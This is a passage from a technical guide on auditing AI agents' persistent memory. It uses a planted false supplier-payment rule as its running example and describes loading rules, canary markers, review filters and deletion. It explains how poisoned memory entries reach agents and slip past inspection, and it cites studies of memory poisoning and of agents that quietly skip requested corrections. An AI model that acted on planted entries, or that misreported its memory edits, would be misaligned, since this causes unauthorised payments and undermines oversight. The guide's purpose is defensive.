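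4. Search for each code in every place where a copy might be, including transcripts, backups and other systems to which the agent can write. Search for the code alone, because a summary may reword the rest of the sentence. A rewrite can also drop the code, so search for "stapler" as well. When a marker turns up somewhere that no list covers, add that place to the next audit and find out what else is there.

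5. In new sessions, ask the agent several times about each marker, both directly and through a small task that needs the fact. Include the codes that nobody planted, to see how often the agent claims to recognise something it has never received. These questions can themselves create entries. On ChatGPT, a temporary chat avoids this, because it can use existing memories but doesn't create or update any. If the agent gives the location of a planted cabinet that appears on no list, at least one copy has escaped the enumeration.

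Suppose the manufacturer's operator finds the marker from an email in the nightly summary and in the agent's answers, but not on the list of entries. The operator then knows that text from suppliers' emails can reach a session without being listed, and can search the summaries for "Delta Parts" before session 40 starts.

As with behavioural tests, a clean result leaves some doubt. A list that includes all 20 markers could still be missing about 14% of similar entries, and it would take about 60 markers without a miss to lower that limit to 5%. Markers also test only the routes used to plant them. If the agent can save text by a route nobody has thought of, every marker may appear where it should while that text appears on no list, so the operator should review the agent's write permissions each time.

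## Can an operator know what will be loaded?

Even with a complete list of entries, the manufacturer's operator doesn't know which of them session 40 will receive, or whether the software will shorten them first. The text that memory contributes to a context can be written as:

$$C = T(R(S, q, t, h))$$

Here *S* is the store, *q* is the task, *t* is the time, and *h* is anything else the software uses, such as the user's recently opened projects. The loading rule *R* selects entries, and *T* trims them to fit. An auditor who has read every entry knows *S* but still has to find out the rest.

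Even if software only trims stored text before sending it to the model, an auditor who reads the stored version can be misled. According to Anthropic, Claude Code removes stand-alone HTML comments (notes between `<!--` and `-->`) from CLAUDE.md files before it sends them to Claude. If someone in finance added a comment that the Delta Parts exemption is false, an auditor who opened the file would see the correction, but Claude wouldn't unless it opened the file itself. Similarly, Cloudflare's *Conversation state and memory*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, explains that the software can send the model a summary in place of older messages, or shortened copies of long ones, while the database keeps the originals.

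Many agents summarise older parts of a conversation to make room, a step known as compaction. VelvetShark, a maintainer of OpenClaw, says Meta's director of alignment lost control of her agent because compaction dropped instructions she had given in conversation.

Four kinds of loading rule are common, and many products combine them.

| Loading rule | What an operator must know to predict the result |
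|---|---|
| Fixed files | The files and their size limits |
| Most recent items | The store just before the session starts |
| Similarity ranking | The task, the scoring formula and every competing entry |
| Selection by another model | All of the above, and even then the choice may vary |

### Fixed files

At start-up, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of `MEMORY.md`, the index of Claude's notes, whichever comes first. If the lines average 200 characters, it loads only about 125 of them. When Claude writes past a limit, the write still succeeds, but Claude Code returns an error with an instruction to shorten the file. If Claude doesn't shorten it, Claude Code leaves out everything past the limit at the next load, although an auditor who opens the file will still see it.

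The notes themselves don't load at the start. If the Delta Parts rule is in a note called `supplier_terms.md`, only its index line loads when session 40 starts, and Claude decides during the session whether to open the note. The operator can predict that the index line will load, but not whether Claude will open the note.

Instruction files follow a different rule. Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md file in full up to 4 MiB and skips a larger one. At launch, it loads the files in the folder where the user started it and in every folder above. It adds files in subfolders only when Claude reads something there. The purchasing agent may therefore get different instructions when started in `purchasing/` than when started in `purchasing/invoices/`. The operator can use `/context` to see what the current session loaded. The `/memory` command doesn't show this, because it lists file locations, including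 some for files that don't exist yet.

Hermes Agent, made by the AI company Nous Research, has a simpler rule. At the start of each session, it puts two files into the system prompt, one with up to 2,200 characters of notes and one with up to 1,375 characters about the user, according to the company's *Persistent Memory*. If the agent tries to write more than a file can hold, the write fails, so it can't save text that would be cut off when the file is loaded. An operator who reads both files just before a session starts has read everything that will be loaded from them.

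That block doesn't change until the session ends. Later edits are saved to disk immediately but don't reach the running prompt. A conversation on Telegram or Discord can continue as one session for weeks, even after the computer restarts, so the operator could be reading today's file while the agent works from last month's copy. Each Hermes profile also has its own folder, so the operator has to check which profile the agent is using. The agent can also search past conversations, and any external memory service the operator has connected may add more text.

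### The most recent items

Bernstein, a program that starts and coordinates agents, keeps a log of every turn in a task. A turn is one message from the user, the agent, the system or a tool. When Bernstein starts an agent on a task with earlier sessions, it loads the task's most recent turns regardless of their content, according to Bernstein's *Long-running session memory*. The number of turns loaded is configurable, and the sample code uses ten.

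An operator can get an exact preview by calling the same function with the same settings just before the agent starts. If another session adds turns in the meantime, the preview will be out of date. Ten turns may cover only part of one session, because every tool result counts as a turn.

In the Delta Parts case, the turn from session 12 would probably have dropped out of the ten long before session 40. But Bernstein also has a keyword search, which covers every task by default and can go back much further. If the agent searched for "Delta Parts", the search could return the old turn. Loading only recent items therefore protects the operator less against old entries if the agent can also search.

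### Similarity ranking

Many stores give each entry a score and load those with the highest scores. Suppose the purchasing agent's store has three places to fill and uses this formula:

$$\text{score} = 0.7 \times \text{similarity} + 0.3 \times \text{recency}$$

Similarity measures how closely an entry's meaning matches the task. Recency starts near 1 for a new entry and falls towards 0 as the entry ages. For example, a buyer asks about this week's delivery from Delta Parts, and the store holds four entries.

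| Entry | Similarity | Recency | Score | Loads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gasket deliveries have moved to Friday | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.760 | Yes |
| The freight company has a new contact | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.695 | Yes |
| The loading dock closes at noon | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.645 | Yes |
| Invoices from Delta Parts need no purchase order | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.620 | No |

The false rule scores too low to load, so an operator who inspects this session's context will find nothing wrong. When the buyer then asks the agent to pay a Delta Parts invoice, the rule's similarity rises to 0.95 and its score to 0.725. Even if the other entries keep their scores, the rule now ranks second and loads instead of the note about the loading dock. The rule can do the most damage in this task, and it has loaded without any change to the store.

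The operator can also work backwards from the third entry's score of 0.645. To beat it, the false rule needs a similarity above (0.645 − 0.06) / 0.7, or about 0.84. The operator could run the formula on a range of typical tasks to see which ones give the rule a similarity above that threshold.

Time alone can change the result. Suppose the recency score halves every 30 days and nobody adds an entry for a month. If the buyer then repeats the delivery question, the four scores become 0.625, 0.575, 0.5325 and 0.59, in the order of the table. The false rule now ranks second, because halving the recency score takes more points from recent entries.

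OpenClaw's search multiplies relevance by a recency factor with a 30-day half-life and by an importance factor, according to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*. Ageing therefore reduces all scores by the same proportion and can't reorder existing entries. Two sessions with the same store and the same question can still rank entries differently, because the search favours entries from up to four recently active code repositories, and a new session starts with that list empty. The ranking can also change if the service that compares meanings is unavailable, because the search may then match words alone, as OpenClaw warns in its troubleshooting advice.

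Even simple keyword retrieval can change which memories an agent keeps. In *Three Systems, Three Answers to the Same Question*, oldeucryptoboi describes Carnival9, an agent program that loads up to five past lessons based on how many words they share with the task. The scoring isn't random, but each retrieval adds to a lesson's usage count, and when the store exceeds 100 lessons, the program removes those with the lowest counts. An operator who repeatedly tests the live store could therefore help a false lesson survive, so tests should run on a copy.

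### Selection by another model

OpenClaw can also have a second agent search memory before the main model replies. By default, this happens only if the message refers to the past and the ordinary rules found no strong match. The second agent returns either nothing or a summary, so the main model may receive wording that matches no stored entry. If the search takes too long or fails, the main model may reply without its result.

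This makes the context hard to predict even for someone who knows the store and the question. OpenClaw's *How active memory works* recommends using the feature when continuity matters more than "raw prompt determinism", and calls it a poor fit for automation. The feature doesn't run in one-off automated jobs, so a purchasing agent run that way by a nightly script wouldn't use it, but one that chats with buyers could.

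Claude Code may use a similar method. By examining its files and prompts from outside, oldeucryptoboi concluded that a smaller model reads the descriptions of Claude's notes and selects up to five for each query. Anthropic's documentation mentions only that Claude opens notes with its ordinary file tools. The product is closed source and changes often, so an operator shouldn't rely on either account without checking the installed version. The interface displays messages such as "Recalled 2 memories" when Claude reads its notes.

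### How OpenClaw uses provenance

OpenClaw also labels each indexed passage as coming from the owner, the agent, an untrusted source or the system, and keeps the label in a database outside the text. Writing in an entry that it came from the finance department therefore can't change its label.

| Material | When it can enter the context |
|---|---|
| Instruction files written by people | At the start of every session |
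| `MEMORY.md` and `USER.md` | At the start, if their provenance is eligible and they fit the size limit |
| Daily notes and transcripts | When a search finds them |
| Standing intents (stored reminders to act) | When a message matches their trigger |
| Reports on consolidation | Never |

If the email tool marks its results as coming from the network, the Delta Parts claim gets an untrusted label. It stays in the daily notes, and the agent can reach it only through a search that presents it as untrusted. If the tool doesn't mark its results, the claim may be labeled as coming from the agent, and consolidation could move it into `MEMORY.md`. OpenClaw acknowledges that these exclusions also don't stop a tool with file access from writing to memory directly.

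Eligibility applies to a whole file at session start, so leaving out `MEMORY.md` could remove a correct purchasing rule along with the false one. An operator who opens the file in a text editor can't tell whether it will be left out, because the labels are in the database. Anyone auditing OpenClaw therefore has to read the labels as well as the text.

Descriptions of these rules go out of date quickly. Panaversity, a third-party course, teaches that OpenClaw loads today's and yesterday's daily notes at the start of a session, but according to OpenClaw's architecture page, they load only on recall. That page also describes consolidation as on by default, although the *Dreaming* page described it as off. The operator can settle such questions by checking the installed version's settings and putting a harmless marker in a daily note to see whether it loads.

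### A preview, a log and a replay

Before a run, the operator needs a preview of the exact text that memory will contribute. Cloudflare's kit comes close with `freezeSystemPrompt()`, which returns the assembled system prompt. The kit reuses that text until the developer asks for a refresh, so the model gets what the operator read. However, a searchable collection appears in the prompt only as a line such as "12 entries indexed". The Delta Parts rule could be one of those entries and reach the model later, when the agent searches.

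OpenClaw's `/context` command gives a weaker preview. It can estimate the prompt before a run and show how much of each file will load, but it doesn't print the full text, according to OpenClaw's *Context*. In the sample output, a file of 54,210 characters contributes only 20,962. If a store ranks entries, the preview also depends on the task, so the manufacturer's operator should preview several typical tasks, including a Delta Parts invoice without a purchase order.

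A preview is most useful if the operator can act on it. Claude Code has a hook that logs which instruction files load, when and why, but Anthropic notes that it can't block a load. A different hook, `UserPromptSubmit`, can stop a prompt before it reaches Claude. The operator could have it search the memory files and block the prompt if it finds an unapproved rule. This hook should also be set to `onFailure: "block"`, because otherwise a crash would let the prompt through. After correcting the file, the operator would start a new session.

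During the run, the software should record what it loaded. For the invoice question, a useful log entry might contain the following.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Task and time | Pay Delta Parts invoice, 09:14 | To connect the load with a decision |
| Entry and version | `delta-parts-terms`, version 3 | To find the exact wording after an edit |
| Score and its parts | 0.725 (similarity 0.95, recency 0.20) | To explain the choice |
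| Rank and nearest loser | Second of three; next score 0.645 | To see how close the choice was |
| Rule version | Formula, comparison model, size limits | To notice a change in the software |
| Truncation | 48 of 48 characters loaded | To know whether the model got the whole entry |

The version of the loading rule matters because defaults change. OpenClaw's page on context gives a limit of 20,000 characters per file, but an earlier copy gives 12,000. A 15,000-character file would load in full under the higher limit but lose part of its text under the lower one, even if nobody had edited it.

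Some software already records parts of this. Agent Memory MCP, an open-source memory server, has an optional debug mode that shows the filters and the components of the score for every result. OpenClaw hides the text that its second agent adds to the prompt, but the `/trace raw` command displays it, according to OpenClaw's *Session controls*.

Claude Code can send records of its activity to a monitoring system, but by default these records leave out prompts and tool contents. Anthropic offers a more detailed mode that can log the system prompt, up to 60 kilobytes by default, and recommends it only for debugging. That log would still omit the CLAUDE.md files, because Claude Code sends them as a user message after the system prompt. LangWatch, a monitoring product, documents another setting that records the whole request and response for every model call. This setting comes closest to showing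 everything the model received, though it doesn't show why an entry was loaded.

To explain afterwards why certain entries were loaded, the operator needs to run the loading rule again on the same inputs. That requires a copy of the store and its search index from the time of the session, the exact task, the clock time, the rule version and any temporary conditions, such as OpenClaw's list of active repositories. If the second run returns different entries, either an input is missing or the software has changed.

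When a model selects which entries to load, replays can only show how likely an entry is to load. If the model picks the Delta Parts rule in 14 of 20 replays, the operator knows that the rule loads often, but not whether it loaded in session 40. The operator can find that out only from a record of that session, and OpenClaw deletes the second agent's transcript after each run unless the operator changes a setting.

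### Better selection and riskier logs

Some developers would accept a less predictable context in return for better answers. OpenClaw argues that as stores grow, selecting relevant material works better than loading everything. Its *Active memory* cites LongMemEval, a benchmark for long-term memory, as evidence that simple search does well on direct facts but less well on questions that involve time or several sessions. OpenClaw brings in the second agent for those questions.

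This argument applies mainly to large stores. Hermes limits its two files to a combined 3,575 characters, so it can load both in full without selecting entries.

An operator also doesn't have to use adaptive selection for every entry. The manufacturer could keep its payment rules in a file that always loads and let the agent search for prices and delivery dates. It could allow automatic loading only for entries that somebody has approved. The agent would have to search for any other entry itself, which leaves a visible tool call. This would be less convenient, and the agent might miss a delivery note, but that usually does less harm than an unauthorised payment.

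The objection to full logs is harder to answer, because a log of everything the model received is a second memory store. OpenClaw's *Advanced overrides and transcripts* warns that exported search transcripts accumulate quickly on busy sessions and contain hidden prompt text and recalled memories. If 500 sessions a day each loaded 60,000 characters, OpenClaw's default limit for all startup files combined, the log would grow by 30 million characters a day. It could contain supplier prices, passwords from tool results and personal details about staff, and the next audit would have to cover it too.

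A shorter log can avoid most of this. If the store keeps old versions, the software can record each entry's identifier, version and score, and the operator can look up the wording when necessary. This works only while the version exists, and Anthropic's managed store may keep it for as little as 30 days. Plain files that an agent overwrites have no old version to look up, so the log has to include the text or point to a backup.

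Recording a hash instead of the text may not keep the text private. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so anyone with the log could hash every possible birth date and find the match. A hash is still useful for checking that a saved copy is the text that loaded. For the purchasing agent, a reasonable compromise is to log identifiers and scores for every session, and to save the full text only for sessions in which the agent can make payments, with restricted access and a fixed expiry date.

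## Can reviewers and filters find harmful or outdated entries?

Suppose the manufacturer's store has grown to 5,000 entries. The operator has a complete list and knows the loading rule, but a reviewer still has to notice the one sentence that excuses Delta Parts from purchase orders. At 30 seconds an entry, reading the whole store would take about 42 hours, and the agents would keep adding entries in the meantime. Most operators will therefore need filters, which are searches or programs that pick out the entries a person should read first.

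### What to search for

| Filter | What it selects | Would it flag the Delta Parts line? |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Entries based on material from outside the firm | Yes, if the store recorded the email |
| Author | Entries an agent wrote without a request | Yes, along with most of the store |
| Session | Everything written in one session | Only once somebody suspects session 12 |
| Date | Entries nobody has confirmed for a set time | Only after that time has passed |
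| Scope | Entries that cover more users, tasks or cases than their source did | Yes, if the source shows that the exception was for one delivery |
| Instruction-like wording | Commands such as "always", "never" or "ignore" | No, because it reads as a statement of fact |
| Secrets | Passwords, keys and account numbers | No |
| Contradiction with a trusted record | Entries that disagree with, for example, the purchasing policy | Yes, if the filter can read the policy |

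The filters for wording and secrets need only the text of an entry, so an operator can run them on any store. However, Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which plain false statements got past the content screening. Giving less weight to entries from untrusted sources could recover accuracy, but it could also exclude true entries. The purchasing agent would have this problem with every price and delivery date, because they come from suppliers.

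Filtering by author helps an auditor find the entries an agent wrote, but it reveals little about whether they are wrong. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) examines an agent that repeatedly searches its own notes, answers a question and stores the answer. Marking entries changed the results only when the marks matched which entries were true, and marking the agent's own writing did not meet that condition.

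The best filter for Delta Parts compares entries with the purchasing policy, because this works however an entry is worded. It can't check entries on subjects that no trusted record covers, such as a buyer's preference for phone calls.

### Checks at writing, at rest and at loading

An operator can run these filters when the agent writes an entry, while the entry is in storage, or just before the agent loads it.

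When the agent writes the Delta Parts line, the software still has the supplier's email and can check who made the claim. A person can also approve the entry then. Lin and colleagues describe VerificAgent, a system in which people check candidate memories before they are added to a fixed set. But a check at this stage can't detect whether a correct entry will be outdated next month.

A check of entries already in storage can compare them with each other and with the latest policy, and the operator can repeat it whenever the policy changes. It can also reveal patterns across entries. Lin and colleagues warn that a cluster of slightly biased entries may shift an agent's behaviour long before any single entry triggers a safety classifier.

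When loading entries, the software can check them against the current task. An old purchasing policy may help answer a question about last year's accounts but shouldn't guide today's payment. Two entries that each pass a check alone may also contradict each other when loaded together. Far fewer entries need checking at this stage. In one experiment that Lin and colleagues cite, planted entries succeeded in 76.6% of the cases where the agent's search retrieved them but in only 35.6% of all cases, so the search must have missed them more than half the time. However, a person has little time to review the entries because the agent is waiting to start work.

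### Harmful entries that read like ordinary notes

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested what happens when an agent saves a user's doubtful claim. They ran the 1,600 tasks in their benchmark, PASB, on Hermes Agent and OpenClaw with sixteen models. In one task, the user insists during a five-turn chat that throwing belongings away is never right. The researchers then erased the conversation and opened a new chat, in which the user asked for a guide to clearing cluttered rooms. The claim could reach the new chat only through the agent's notes. Another model judged whether the later answers relied on the claim.

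The later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and in 35.6% when it hadn't. Part of this difference may come from agents saving claims they were already likely to accept. But when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, the difference was still 28.4 percentage points. The newest models relied on the claims less often overall, though a saved note still raised their rate from 16.8% to 40.8%.

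The notes also made claims look better founded than they were. Mao and colleagues report that in 38.8% of runs the claim sounded more authoritative in the note than when the user stated it, and that in 25% the note left out who had made the claim. It isn't clear what these percentages are shares of, because for one model the rate of overstated notes was higher than the rate of saved notes. In one example, OpenClaw recorded a user's passing opinion as a settled part of the user's background and philosophy, and someone who read only that note would have no reason to doubt it.

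Mao and colleagues then tried several repairs on one model, MiniMax-M3. The table shows how often later answers on the same subject still relied on the claim.

| Repair | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| The user tells the agent to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

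Asking the agent to edit its notes worked better than retracting the claim, but about three quarters of the saved claims were still there. An operator who finds a false entry should therefore change the file or record directly and reread it, because an agent asked to make the edit may not do it. Treating every note as unverified had the largest effect, but the test didn't measure how many correct notes the agent then ignored.

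An agent can also store something false even when nobody has made a false claim. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what agents stored about proposals that the user had never acknowledged. Between 86% and 100% of the stored proposals appeared as confirmed information or facts about the user. When the original proposal had limits, one agent, OpenJarvis, kept them in only 4% to 11% of cases. The Delta Parts exception may have lost its limit in the same way.

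When someone plants an entry, the user may see nothing unusual. In tests for *ZoneClaw* (2026), an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 readily stored claims from outside sources, and whenever a stored claim caused a hidden side effect, the user's task still succeeded.

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains how dreaming, the company's name for consolidation between sessions, can correct mistakes in memory. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian news report on this research, describes an example from Anthropic that involved no attacker. While playing Pokémon Red, Claude noted that a building stood east of a mountain when it stood to the west. Each time Claude left the building, it believed it had already crossed the mountain. It fell from the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous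 town. During dreaming, the model compared the note with the word-for-word session log and corrected it. Claude then reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps.

The false note was an ordinary statement about a location, so a search for suspicious wording would have missed it. The log exposed the error because it recorded what had happened in the game. Anthropic chose this example to show that dreaming can work, so it doesn't indicate how often dreaming catches a false note.

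### Entries that used to be true

Many bad entries were correct when the agent wrote them. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because it ranks higher in a search. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether outdated entries can make an agent do worse than with no memory. Their simulated agent learned which way of using a tool worked for each kind of task, and then the correct answers reversed.

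| Memory | Success after the reversal |
|---|---|
| None | 30.9% |
| Append-only (keeps every entry in use) | 21.0% |
| Last write wins (a new success replaces the old entry) | 21.0% |
| TEPA (withdraws contradicted entries) | 95.0% |

Replacing old entries didn't help in this test, because the software saved only successful attempts. The outdated entry stayed in use until the agent succeeded in a new way, which the entry itself made less likely. TEPA also counts failures. It groups entries by subject, withdraws an entry after enough contrary results, and archives it for auditors.

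Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when outdated entries do more harm than the rest of the memory does good:

$$\xi \eta > b$$

Here *ξ* is the probability that an outdated entry loads, *η* is the probability that the agent follows it once it has loaded, and *b* is how much the entries that are still correct raise the success rate. Suppose an old delivery rule loads in half of the relevant tasks and the agent follows it in 60% of those cases, causing errors in 30% of the relevant tasks. If the correct entries raise success by only 20 percentage points, the agent would do better without memory.

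The 95% figure shows that the mechanism works under controlled conditions, but the agent in those tests was a fixed program, not a language model. The researchers also supplied the rule for deciding when two entries concerned the same subject. In a real memory store, software may not recognise that "Delta" and "Delta Parts Ltd" are the same supplier.

In one test in *StaleBench* (2026), a model called glm-4.6 updated a store by comparing each new entry with the five most similar old ones. When the entries had a consistent label for their subject, the current version of a fact came first in 95% of searches. Without the label, this fell to 71%, and outdated versions came first in 22%. When a new entry used a short form of a name, the comparison often missed the older entry with the full name, so the older entry wasn't corrected. An operator searching for outdated supplier terms should therefore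 try every name and abbreviation the firm uses.

Some agents also keep outdated values after the user has clearly changed them. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* found that Hermes did this in 27% to 47% of test cases.

A model can check entries more easily when it can see the current facts. In *When Memory Lies* (2026), researchers stored 64 notes about which squares of a grid were safe, changed some of the squares, then gave a model the current grid and asked which notes were still true. The manufacturer could similarly give a filter the latest supplier contracts. Without them, the filter could only guess from an entry's age.

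An outdated entry may still be partly useful. In *MemTransfer* (2026), agents had to reach a target after a familiar route was blocked. Success fell for every type of memory, but agents with full records or memories of past attempts still did better than those with only working memory. The old records still gave the right destination, even though the route was wrong. If a supplier note has an old price and a current phone number, the operator should correct the price and keep the rest.

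### Four harmful entries among a hundred false alarms

Suppose 5 of the manufacturer's 5,000 entries are harmful. A filter catches 80% of harmful entries and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones:

$$5 \times 0.80 = 4 \text{ harmful entries flagged}$$

$$4{,}995 \times 0.02 \approx 100 \text{ harmless entries flagged}$$

The filter flags about 104 entries for the reviewer, of which only 4 are harmful, and misses one other harmful entry. If checking the source and the policy takes five minutes per entry, the review takes almost nine hours. That is much less than reading the whole store would take, but after twenty false alarms in a row, a tired reviewer may also dismiss the Delta Parts entry. If the reviewer recognises 80% of the harmful entries that the filter flags, the filter and reviewer together catch only 64% of all harmful entries.

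Even five harmful entries could matter in this store, where they make up 0.1% of the total. Lin and colleagues cite an attack called AgentPoison that succeeded more than 80% of the time with under 0.1% of the entries poisoned.

The filter in this example is hypothetical, and a real one may do worse. The best model check in Liu and Zhao's tests caught 41% of unsupported entries and wrongly rejected 6.1% of supported ones. At those rates, a filter would find about 2 of the 5 harmful entries and raise about 305 false alarms. This comparison is rough because an unsupported entry isn't necessarily harmful.

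Operators should also measure how often human reviewers catch false entries. They can do this by adding 20 invented entries to a copy of the review queue, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If the reviewers catch 16, their estimated rate is 80%, but with so few entries the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The invented entries should resemble real notes, since obvious ones would make the reviewers look better than they are.

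The operator can reduce false alarms by first selecting the entries that could do serious harm. Suppose 400 of the 5,000 entries could affect a payment, and these include all 5 harmful ones. Running the same filter on only those 400 would flag 4 harmful entries and about 8 harmless ones, so about a third of the flagged entries would be harmful. This works only if the first selection doesn't miss a harmful entry. A search for the word "payment" would miss the Delta Parts line, so the search also needs words such as "invoice", "purchase order" and "approval".

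Reviewing only the entries that two filters both flag would also cut false alarms. If their mistakes were independent, two filters like the one above would both flag an average of 3.2 harmful entries and about 2 harmless ones. But two filters that look for suspicious wording would probably miss the same plainly worded harmful entry. Pairing a wording filter with a comparison against the purchasing policy would work better.

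### Quarantine and sampling

Quarantine keeps a flagged entry in the store but stops it from loading until someone decides what to do with it. For the Delta Parts rule, this does little harm, because the agent keeps asking for purchase orders. But if the flagged entry is a correct note that deliveries have moved to Friday, a driver may arrive to find the loading dock closed. The manufacturer should therefore quarantine payment rules automatically and let delivery notes load with a warning until a reviewer has seen them. Each quarantined entry also needs a review deadline, or the hundred entries flagged by mistake could stay out of use for months.

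TEPA has a built-in form of quarantine. A new claim can't become active until at least three observations support it. This would delay the Delta Parts rule, but if the software only counted observations, three copies of the same email would be enough to activate it. The operator should require support from separate sources, or approval from the finance department for anything that changes how the firm pays.

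Random sampling is a poor way to find rare entries. If a reviewer reads 300 of the 5,000 entries, the chance of seeing at least one of the 5 harmful ones is about 27%. Raising that chance to 95% would require reading about 2,250 entries. Sampling works much better for common problems. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen entries are outdated, the operator can estimate that between 22% and 40% of the store is outdated, which is enough to decide whether it needs a thorough clean-up.

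### Smaller stores

An operator could also keep few enough entries for a person to read them all. The best-known evidence is the Pokémon comparison that Illingworth cites, in which the model with far fewer files won more badges. According to Qubit, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote almost a million characters of notes in about 10,000 steps, while Claude Fable 5 wrote about 43,000 characters in ten files (Illingworth gives nine). Many of Sonnet's notes quickly went out of date, and it once spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move.

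Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that this comparison used one game per model. The models also differed, so the result doesn't show that deleting 400 files would have helped Sonnet.

The same research also shows that memory can help a great deal. IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it on questions about a database. In another test, Claude built a collection of linked pages from about 350,000 company documents. As the number of dreaming sessions grew from 2 to 128, the share of 25 questions that it answered well enough rose from 13% to 48%. A larger set of notes can therefore be useful if something keeps it organised.

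Trimming can also remove useful information. *AMBER* (2026) compared web agents that overwrite their notes with agents that only add to them. Overwriting sometimes erased evidence that the agent had recorded correctly. After a website rejected an action, the overwriting agent repeated it 1.95 times on average, while the agent that kept its earlier notes repeated it 1.29 times. These results concern notes within a single task, but a yearly clean-up could also delete the only record of why a supplier lost its credit terms.

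What an agent stores may matter more than how many files it keeps. Anthropic attributes Fable 5's advantage to recording only what the game didn't display, such as strategies it had tried. Fable 5 didn't need to store its money or position because it could read them from the screen. The purchasing agent could likewise look up prices and delivery dates in the firm's systems and store only what no other record contains. If that left 300 entries, one person could read them all in two and a half hours. Payment rules would stay in the purchasing policy, so a reviewer who found any line about purchase orders in the agent's memory would know that it didn't belong there.

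## Does deleting an entry end its effect?

Suppose a reviewer finds the entry "Invoices from Delta Parts need no purchase order", recognises it as false and clicks "delete". Whether the agent stops acting on the rule depends on what the button removes. "Delete" can mean several different actions, depending on the operator or product.

| Action | What happens | Where the Delta Parts rule can survive |
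|---|---|---|
| Hiding | The software uses the entry less often or avoids mentioning it | In the store, where another search can find it |
| Archiving | The entry leaves normal searches but stays on file | In the archive, which someone can search or restore |
| Deleting the record | The software removes one stored entry | In summaries, transcripts and search indexes |
| Deleting derived entries | The software also removes or rebuilds what it made from the entry | In open sessions, backups and copies without a recorded link |
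| Clearing a running context | The operator ends or rebuilds a session that received the text | In anything that session has already written |
| Removing backups and remnants | The operator destroys old copies or makes them unreadable | In copies outside the operator's control |

Many research systems hide rarely used entries by letting them fade. Ding and colleagues point out that a faded entry is still there and the right query can retrieve it. If the false rule had faded, a buyer's question about a Delta Parts invoice could still bring it back. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an archiving system, Kumiho, that keeps every revision and leaves withdrawn ones out of searches unless someone explicitly asks for them. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) gives a stricter definition of deletion, which also requires removing every message derived from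 the deleted content.

Some commercial stores don't meet that definition with a single call. AWS warns that deleting an event leaves the long-term information that a model extracted from it, so the operator also has to delete that information with the separate call in AWS's *Delete memory records*. Zep, a hosted memory service, stores people, places and facts in a graph and links them to "episodes", its word for source material such as messages. According to Zep's *Deleting data from the graph*, deleting an episode does not regenerate a summary that other episodes also contributed to, so the summary may still contain the deleted information. Operators can use the API to look up which episodes each item is associated with, according to Zep's *Episode metadata projection*, so they could list the summaries to check before deleting the supplier's email.

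### Why deletion has to come before the load

Deleting the stored entry after session 40 has received the false rule does not remove the rule from that session's context, or from any plan, reply or conversation summary in which the agent may have repeated it.

In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters, using 280 test sessions built from three existing benchmarks and run on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In each session, the agent received a piece of information, such as a home address, through memory or a tool result and used it in its work. The researchers then tried several ways of making the session forget the information and checked whether it came up again in a normal task. In a smaller sample, they also asked six different questions designed to draw it out.

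A third test checked for influence that the agent never stated. The agent chose between two nearly identical service providers after the user had withdrawn an earlier preference against one of them. An agent that had never seen the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time, so any higher rate suggests that the preference still affected the choice.

| What the operator does | Information comes up in a normal task | Any of six questions reveals it | Agent avoids the provider |
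|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletes the stored record | 86–100% | Not reported | 100% |
| Tells the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% | 100% |
| Removes the source text but keeps the agent's summaries and plans | 39–94% | 73–97% | 80% |
| Replays the session from just before the information entered | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| Restarts the session without the information | 0% | 0% | 32% |

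Deleting the stored record had no effect on the running session. Telling the agent to forget seemed to help, but when the researchers asked what it had been told to forget, that question alone revealed the information in at least 87% of cases. In the provider test, the agent never stated the withdrawn preference, even when it followed that preference every time. The purchasing agent could likewise pay a Delta Parts invoice without mentioning any exemption, and a search of its replies for "purchase order" would find nothing.

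Yao and colleagues call their goal execution-state unlearning, meaning that after a request to forget, the agent should behave as if it had never received the information. Their method for reaching it, Provenance-Guided Selective Replay, rebuilds part of the session. The software goes back to a checkpoint just before the information arrived, removes it from the recorded inputs and runs the later steps again. If the session has *T* steps and the information entered at step *τ*, the number of steps to repeat is:

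$$T - \tau + 1$$

If an entry arrives at step *τ* = 41 of a 50-step session, the operator has to rerun the last 10 steps. If it loads at the start, *τ* = 1 and the operator has to rerun all 50. Most automatically loaded memory loads at the start, and for session 40 the operator might as well restart.

When the information arrives later, replay can save a good deal of computing. It recomputed an average of 133 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 1,235 for a complete restart. But an ordinary cache of the unchanged beginning already reduced the restart to 202 tokens, and the remaining saving required knowing which later steps were unrelated to the information. Replay also requires control over the model's saved numerical state, which operators who rent a model through an API usually don't have.

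Replay can't undo actions outside the session, such as a payment. It also reuses people's messages unchanged. If a buyer had replied "Good, then skip the purchase order for Delta", the replay would feed that reply back to the agent unless the operator removed it too.

### Matched agents, with and without the secret

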